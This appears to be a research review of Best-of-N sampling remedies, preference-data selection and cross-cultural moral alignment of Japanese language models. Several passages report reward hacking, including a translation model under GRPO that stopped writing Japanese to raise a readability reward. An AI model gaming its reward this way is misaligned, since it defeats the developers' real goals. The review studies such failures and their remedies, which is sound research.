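RBoN-KL never beat BoN, and its win rate fell as low as 13.9%. This is partly because Ichihara and colleagues tried no β below 0.0001, which was the best value on the training prompts in all fifteen settings. With β = 0, RBoN-KL would have matched BoN at 50%, and in the 2024 experiments the best β had often been zero or much smaller than 0.0001. In the new tests, the lowest win rates came with SHP-Large and SHP-XL, whose scores probably lie in a narrow range, judging by MBR-BoN's smaller β values. Log-probabilities can differ by hundreds between two texts, so when the scores are close, even a weight of 0.0001 can make the penalty outweigh the reward.

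The KL penalty also acts much like a penalty on long answers, because a response's probability under the reference policy had a correlation of between −0.85 and −0.92 with its length. The correlation between that probability and Eurus's score was −0.22 on AlpacaFarm, −0.10 on helpfulness and 0.09 on harmlessness, so staying close to the reference policy in this sense did little or nothing for quality.

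The scores of SRBoN-KL are stranger, because it did worse than random sampling in ten of the fifteen settings. Its formula returns a response with probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β). As β approaches zero, this should become BoN, with a win rate near 50%. In the experiments, however, it did badly at every β, and the tuned value was 20, the highest available, in eleven settings. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the real reward errors may have been too large for the theorem to apply, or that the weak link between probability and reward caused the low scores. Neither would explain why SRBoN-KL failed to match BoN at a tiny β. They do not describe how they computed the distribution, so the cause is unknown, and these scores are weak evidence against the method itself.

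### A penalty on short answers

Since the KL penalty favours short responses, Ichihara and colleagues also tried the opposite. Their length-based version returns the response with the highest value of

R(x, y) − β / |y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens. With β = 20, a 50-token answer loses 0.4 and a 200-token answer loses 0.1. They derive the formula from the distance between the chosen response and a distribution that favours short texts, but they add this distance to the reward instead of subtracting it. The method is really a bonus for length, and it does nothing to keep the choice close to the language model.

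This simple rule did about as well as MBR-BoN and needs no embeddings. Its win rate was higher than MBR-BoN's in nine settings, lower in five and tied in one, although its best win rate was 54.8% and MBR-BoN's was 62.2%. Ichihara and colleagues write that it never underperformed BoN. One score of 49.9% is an exception, but the difference is far too small to matter.

A bigger worry is that the gain could come from how Eurus, the judge, scores length. Among the five responses that OASST scored highest for each prompt, Eurus tended to give longer ones higher scores, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.28, compared with only 0.07 to 0.11 among all responses. If Eurus gives higher scores for length itself, a length bonus would raise its scores without making the answers better. The evidence for this is mixed, since the two largest gains came with SHP-Large and SHP-XL on harmlessness, where the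 same correlations were just 0.10 and 0.13. The study includes no human judgments, which could settle the matter.

### Remedies by other researchers

The worst-case theorem describes what a method maximizes. It does not limit how far the chosen response can fall short of a good one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved limits of this kind. They measured the proxy's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error on responses from π_ref. They then compared BoN with any better policy, and defined a coverage number C that is large when π_ref rarely writes the responses that the better policy favours. Leaving out constants and logarithms, BoN's shortfall in average true reward is at most

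C / N + ε √N.

More samples shrink the first term because a good response is more likely to be among them. They increase the second term because choosing the best of N can make a response up to N times as likely, even a rare one that the proxy overrates. Even with the ideal N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while no algorithm can guarantee less than order ε. For ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is roughly 0.046.

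Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the lower figure with a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence. It computes a reward threshold from the samples, rejects every response below it, and accepts the others with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. For a fixed β, drawing more samples cannot push the result below a guaranteed level. The KL penalty can fail to provide this guarantee at any β, which counts against the objective behind SRBoN-KL. Huang and colleagues mention Jinnai's work only in passing and compare their algorithm with BoN.

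BoN looks better when the goal is a high win rate. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this is the more natural goal, because annotators only compare responses and nobody observes a true numerical reward. They measure the proxy's quality by how often it puts two typical responses in the wrong order. They prove that, by this standard, BoN with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the chi-squared method can be far from optimal.

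Best-of-N (BoN) sampling can still lead to reward hacking if N is too large. One proposed variant draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M. With M = 16, it picks from the top 8 of 128 responses, or the top 64 of 1,024. Because the selected fraction stays at 1/M, drawing more samples does not make the selection more extreme, but a developer still has to choose M.

Sriraman and Block list Jinnai's method among several "ad hoc" remedies without guarantees that substantially improve on BoN's. This is fair as a point about theory, since the worst-case theorem contains no such bound. They ran no experiments, so their work does not show how MBR-BoN compares in practice. It does suggest a tougher test, which is to compare MBR-BoN to BoN with a tuned N. That would be a stronger baseline than the one in the table, where the win rates compare methods with a tuned β to BoN with all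 128 samples.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how to do that tuning in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Their algorithm HedgeTune looks for this point using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It can set N for BoN, or the strength λ for soft best-of-N, which returns each of the N responses with probability proportional to exp(λR). SRBoN-KL should be equivalent to soft best-of-N with λ = 1/β if the samples are used to approximate the reference policy.

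In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) credit soft best-of-N partly to Jinnai's 2024 paper. They found, in theory and experiments, that soft best-of-N reduces reward hacking, especially when the proxy reward is poor. This is another reason to suspect that SRBoN-KL's scores came from how it was run.

Khalaf and colleagues object that earlier remedies, including regularization as Ichihara and colleagues use it, require extra samples or estimates of extra quantities. For MBR-BoN this adds little time, since comparing the responses is much faster than generating them. HedgeTune also needs true scores, as MBR-BoN does to set β. Tuning the strength of selection only changes how much weight the proxy's ranking gets, so if that ranking always conflicts with the true reward, the best setting is no selection at all. MBR-BoN also uses the similarities between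 responses. With SHP-Large as the proxy on harmlessness, its win rate was 62.2%, compared with 52.7% for random sampling, although a moderate strength of selection might also have done better than random.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) propose the remedy most like RBoN. They also subtract a penalty from each response's reward, but theirs measures how unfamiliar the response is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, then use its prediction error as the penalty, since the error is larger on unusual responses. They proved that this improves on BoN in a simplified linear setting.

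Their experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024, with OASST as the proxy. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, BoN's accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, BoN fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and the penalized version fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response did better than both, ending at 22.1%. As with SHP-Large on harmlessness, a method that used no reward could beat BoN when the proxy was bad enough.

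Yu and colleagues dismiss Jinnai's Wasserstein version as impractical because the computation it needs grows with the square of N. That objection does not apply to the cosine similarity that Jinnai and colleagues used, because the mean embedding can replace the pairwise comparisons. Yu and colleagues did not include MBR-BoN in their main experiments, so those experiments do not show which penalty works better. Their penalty has a plausible advantage on mathematics problems, because a correct solution that the model rarely finds can still look familiar in style and so avoid the penalty, whereas MBR-BoN penalizes it for differing from the other samples.

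### Reward hacking with several rewards

In MBR-BoN, β has to make up for any difference in range between the two scores. Training a model on several rewards raises the same problem, which Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) studied in *MO-GRPO*, an extension of GRPO. In one experiment, they trained a model to translate into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the model stopped writing Japanese because doing so raised its readability score.

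GRPO adds the rewards before rescaling the total, so whichever reward varies most within a group of responses dominates the training signal. Suppose two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Their sum has a correlation of 0.995 with the first and only 0.1 with the second, so the model can ignore the second and lose little total reward. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. In the translation experiment, this was enough to keep the model writing Japanese. Rescaling gives the rewards equal influence, which may not be the balance a user wants, and it does not correct errors in the rewards.

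## Preference data, and whose moral judgments it carries

Regularization works around a poor reward model. More preference data would improve the model, but human judgments are expensive, and most come from English speakers. Jinnai has therefore studied how to get more out of each judgment, and what happens when developers reuse English speakers' judgments to train Japanese models.

### Choosing which responses to label

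One way to build preference pairs for DPO is West-of-N, in which annotators judge all N sampled responses to a prompt and the developer pairs the best with the worst. The pairs are informative, but each costs N labels. Jinnai and Honda (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, proposed a cheaper method, annotation-efficient preference optimization (AEPO). It also samples N responses, but annotators judge only k of them (two, in the experiments). AEPO picks the set Y of k responses with the highest value of

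f_rep(Y) + λ · f_div(Y), where

f_rep(Y) = −(1/N) Σ d(y, y′), summed over each y in Y and all N samples y′, and

f_div(Y) = (1/k) Σ d(y, y′), summed over each y in Y and every other y′ in Y.

The distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The first term favours responses that are typical of the whole sample. Apart from a constant, it is the sum of the chosen responses' MBR objectives. The second term favours responses that differ from each other, and with k = 2 it is the distance between the two responses. λ sets the weight of the second term.

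The reasoning is that similar responses usually deserve similar rewards, so a judgment on a typical response is informative about many others, while judging two near-copies adds little to judging one. In the invented example with responses A to D, λ = 0 selects A and B, which are almost the same. Any λ above 0.5 selects B, the most central response, and D, the outlier. When β is large enough, MBR-BoN avoids D whether it is a bad answer or a rare good one, whereas AEPO uses a human judgment to determine which it is.

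Jinnai and Honda sampled up to 128 responses per prompt from Mistral, trained it with DPO on the resulting pairs and scored the trained models with Eurus. OASST supplied the preference labels in place of annotators. In the first six rows of the table, every method was limited to the same total number of labels, two per available prompt, so West-of-N had to use fewer prompts. The limit does not apply in the last three rows. The win rate was measured on AlpacaFarm against Mistral before DPO.

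| Method | Share of prompts used | Labels per prompt used | Eurus score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | all | 2 | 1058.8 | 57.1% |
| West-of-4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1076.3 | 58.2% |
| West-of-8 | 1/4 | 8 | 1047.4 | 58.0% |
| West-of-128 | 1/64 | 128 | 912.0 | 52.9% |
| AEPO, λ = 0 | all | 2 | 999.0 | 55.3% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | all | 2 | 1105.0 | 60.3% |
| West-of-4, larger budget | all | 4 | 1105.6 | 61.4% |
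| West-of-8, larger budget | all | 8 | 1225.2 | 67.2% |
| West-of-128, larger budget | all | 128 | 1262.8 | 67.3% |

With the same budget, AEPO beat West-of-N and two methods borrowed from active learning, which had win rates of 57.7% and 57.9%. Its advantage in score is modest, since random pairs drawn with a slightly more conservative sampling setting scored 1088.7, and that gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. Its lead in win rate is clearer. Without the diversity term, AEPO did worse than random pairs and, for one paraphrasing prompt, selected the same sentence twice. DPO can't learn from such a pair because the two fractions in its formula cancel out.

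Jinnai says AEPO saves up to 75% of annotation costs while maintaining alignment quality, but the AlpacaFarm results support a smaller figure. AEPO's average score matched West-of-4's with half as many labels, though its win rate was a point lower. To save 75%, AEPO would have to match West-of-8 on the larger budget, and it was seven points behind. Counting labels may understate the saving, since ranking eight responses is harder than comparing two.

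The saving in labels looks larger on harmlessness prompts. An earlier version of the paper, *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024), reported win rates on these prompts of 71.6% for AEPO and 72.4% for West-of-128, which used 64 times as many labels. But random pairs reached 68.3%, so extra labels helped little on these prompts, whichever method used them. On helpfulness prompts, the same version reported 63.0% for West-of-8 and 62.1% for AEPO with an equal budget. AEPO is ahead on all three datasets in the published version, possibly because it was run with three values of λ on the helpfulness prompts instead of only λ = 1.

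AEPO needs fewer labels but more computation. It generates 128 responses per prompt, and choosing the pairs for all the training data took about another 46 hours on a small GPU. Whereas AEPO chooses responses before any are scored, Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, first score the responses in a dataset automatically, then keep the third of the samples with high quality and little variation in score. Training on that third worked as well as or better than training on all the data.

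### Borrowing English judgments

A developer with few local annotators can also translate an English preference dataset, a common practice that could bring in the moral views of English speakers. These views can differ from local ones. For example, a model called Delphi classified greeting someone in Japan with a kiss on the cheek as normal, although people there usually consider it impolite. Jinnai (2024) tested the effect of translation on Japanese models in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, which won the best paper award at its workshop.

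The study concerns commonsense morality, the moral standards that most people in a community accept intuitively. It used two datasets of short sentences with a label for whether the act is wrong. Crowd workers in Japan produced JCM (JCommonsenseMorality), following the method that other researchers had used to collect ETHICS from people in the US, Canada and Britain. To separate the annotators' country from the language, Jinnai machine-translated each dataset into the other language, which gave four training sets of 14,000 sentences each:

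- JCM: Japanese annotators, in Japanese
- JCM-EN: Japanese annotators, in English
- ETHICS-JA: US, Canadian and British annotators, in Japanese
- ETHICS: US, Canadian and British annotators, in English

Jinnai trained three open Japanese models on each set with DPO, using the correct verdict as the preferred response and the wrong verdict as the rejected one. CALM2 (7 billion parameters) and llm-jp (13 billion) were trained from scratch on Japanese and English. Swallow (7 billion) is Meta's mostly English Llama 2 with further training on Japanese text. The table gives each model's accuracy on the JCM and ETHICS test sets. For the models without DPO training, the prompt included three worked examples.

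| Training data | CALM2, JCM | llm-jp, JCM | Swallow, JCM | CALM2, ETHICS | llm-jp, ETHICS | Swallow, ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 0.429 | 0.568 | 0.754 | 0.309 | 0.589 |
| JCM | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.781 | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.788 |
| JCM-EN | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| ETHICS-JA | 0.491 | 0.632 | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.402 | 0.670 |
| ETHICS | 0.534 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 0.783 | 0.409 | 0.661 |

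The main finding is that all three models judged the Japanese sentences in JCM more accurately after training on Japanese judgments in English (JCM-EN) than after training on English speakers' judgments in Japanese (ETHICS-JA). The gap was 19 percentage points for CALM2, 7 for llm-jp and less than 1 for Swallow. Jinnai concludes that cultural differences may be harder for a model to bridge than language differences.

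Averaged over the two languages, training on JCM instead of ETHICS raised accuracy on the JCM test by 22 points for CALM2, 8 for llm-jp and 4 for Swallow. Averaged over the two sources, training in Japanese instead of English raised it by 3, 1 and 3 points. So the source of the judgments mattered much more than the language for CALM2 and llm-jp, and about as much for Swallow.

### Culture or dataset

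It is less clear that culture explains why the source mattered. If it did, training on ETHICS should give a similar advantage on the ETHICS test, and it mostly doesn't. CALM2 scored 0.783 on that test after training on ETHICS and 0.767 after training on JCM-EN, which has the Japanese judgments in English. Its much lower score after training on the original JCM, 0.466, seems to be due to language.

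Swallow's result runs counter to the cultural explanation. It scored highest on ETHICS after training on JCM, with 0.788 against 0.661 after training on ETHICS. Jinnai suggests that Swallow's earlier training in English let it transfer what it learned from one language to the other. That could explain why training in Japanese did no harm, but not why it worked better than training on ETHICS. The llm-jp scores are hard to interpret. They stay between 0.31 and 0.41 on a task with two possible answers, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

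The JCM results also have a simpler possible explanation. The training and test sentences in JCM come from the same project, so they probably share topics, phrasing and ideas about what counts as wrong. A model can learn these patterns without learning anything about Japan. Jinnai acknowledges that the two datasets differ in more than their annotators' nationality, because the JCM team recruited through the Japanese platform CrowdWorks and the ETHICS team used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Translation errors could also make ETHICS-JA worse training data. A better test would have both groups of annotators label the same sentences, then score the models on the ones where the groups disagree.

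### General preference data from English

Developers rarely train on moral judgments alone, so Jinnai ran a second experiment with ordinary prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Jinnai translated the English prompts into Japanese, had CALM2 write two responses to each, and used the OASST reward model to pick the better one. About 40% of OASST's training messages were in English, 40% in Spanish and only 0.4% in Japanese.

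DPO on these pairs raised CALM2's accuracy on JCM from 0.556 to 0.721. Training on JCM itself had raised it to 0.784, so the general data produced about 72% of that gain even though it is not a dataset of moral judgments. The model's average score on a Japanese test of general ability also rose, from 6.1 to 6.7 out of 10. Accuracy on ETHICS fell from 0.754 to 0.612. Jinnai writes in the paper's conclusion that accuracy improved on both datasets, but this contradicts the results table and an earlier passage in which Jinnai attributes the fall to the model losing some of its English fluency.

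This result is reassuring for developers who rely on translated data, but it complicates the cultural explanation. Training on translated ETHICS had lowered CALM2's accuracy on JCM to 0.491, while training on translated everyday prompts, with a reward model trained on almost no Japanese, raised it well above its starting point. CALM2 may have learned moral views from ETHICS that conflict with Japanese ones, and not from the general prompts. It is also possible that CALM2 had already learned most of what JCM tests, and general training made it better at giving a verdict. The reward model, OASST, had also learned some of this. When Jinnai gave it pairs of JCM sentences, one morally wrong and one acceptable, it scored the acceptable one higher 69% of the time.

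The remaining gap between 0.721 and 0.784 could come from the part of Japanese morality that doesn't transfer, as Jinnai suggests, or just from training on sentences like those in the test.

Jinnai illustrates the gap with the sentence "I'm addicted to gambling", which the Japanese annotators labelled as wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, found no moral error but warned of addiction and money problems. CALM2 answered that gambling is morally wrong after training on JCM, but that it could not tell from the text after training on the translated prompts. These differences fit the cultural explanation, but American, Canadian and British annotators did not label the sentence and might have called it wrong too. Jinnai also chose the examples to show GPT-3.5 Turbo failing, although its accuracy over the whole JCM test was 0.757, higher than CALM2's after the general training.

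Another example is about reselling merchandise, which the Japanese annotators also considered wrong. After training on the translated prompts, CALM2 gave the same judgment, on the grounds that people resell anime and video game goods at unfair prices. It probably learned this from the Japanese text it was trained on before any preference training.

### Where cultural knowledge comes from

Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, examined more directly which stage of training supplies such knowledge. Their test, YokaiEval, has 809 multiple-choice questions about yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore. One question asks on which date the yokai Ippondatara is most likely to appear (20 December). GPT-4o drafted the questions from Japanese Wikipedia articles, and people checked each one against a published reference. The questions test factual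 knowledge, so a high score is not evidence that a model shares Japanese moral views.

Tsutsumi and Jinnai tested 31 models and found that those with extra training on Japanese text generally did better than English-centred models of similar general ability in Japanese. The best evidence comes from comparing related models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 48.0% of the questions correctly, and a version with further Japanese training answered 60.9%. The gain was smaller for Llama 3.1 of the same size, from 49.6% to between 51.0% and 53.8%. But size can make up for a lack of Japanese training. Llama 3.3, an English-centred model with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.1%, slightly above the best Japanese-centred model at 63.5%.

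They also trained three older models with DPO on the translated Chatbot Arena data from the morality study. Accuracy on the yokai questions fell from 24.2% to 19.9% for CALM2 and from 15.4% to 11.9% for an earlier llm-jp model, but rose from 34.0% to 42.4% for Swallow. Guessing would get 25%, so the first two models had little knowledge to lose. The same data had raised CALM2's accuracy on JCM by more than 16 points but did not improve its yokai score. This fits the idea that preference training mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows, but the prompts contained no folklore, so they could hardly have taught it any.

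Tsutsumi and Jinnai cite a 2024 study by Rochelle Choenni and colleagues, who found that the language used in fine-tuning can influence a model's cultural values.

### Communities with few annotations

Jinnai sees the morality results as a reason to collect judgments from members of each community, even where translated English data helps. Jinnai and Honda present AEPO as a way to make this affordable, and write that language models would be more useful if they could adapt to groups with little preference data. They also warn that models tailored to one group or person could spread polarized views.

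They tested AEPO for this purpose on CALM2, using 800 JCM sentences for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemma 2, an open Google model, chose the preferred responses by comparing CALM2's responses with the Japanese annotators' labels. AEPO again beat random pairs and West-of-N on the same budget.

One training example, however, shows a limit of the method. The annotators had labelled drinking your own coffee in a café as wrong. With λ = 0.5, AEPO selected two responses that defended it, and Gemma 2 preferred the one that flatly called it "not morally wrong". DPO then trained CALM2 towards the opposite of the Japanese judgment. Jinnai and Honda acknowledge that AEPO can choose only among responses the model writes. A community's view therefore has to appear among the samples before an annotator can prefer it.

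Jinnai also hopes that resistance to reward hacking will help communities with few annotations. A reward model trained on few judgments is likely to be weak, and MBR-BoN helped most when the proxy was weak. But MBR-BoN also favours the language model's typical answers. If CALM2's typical answer is that bringing coffee to a café is acceptable, a large β would favour that answer even when the reward model had correctly learned that Japanese annotators disagree.
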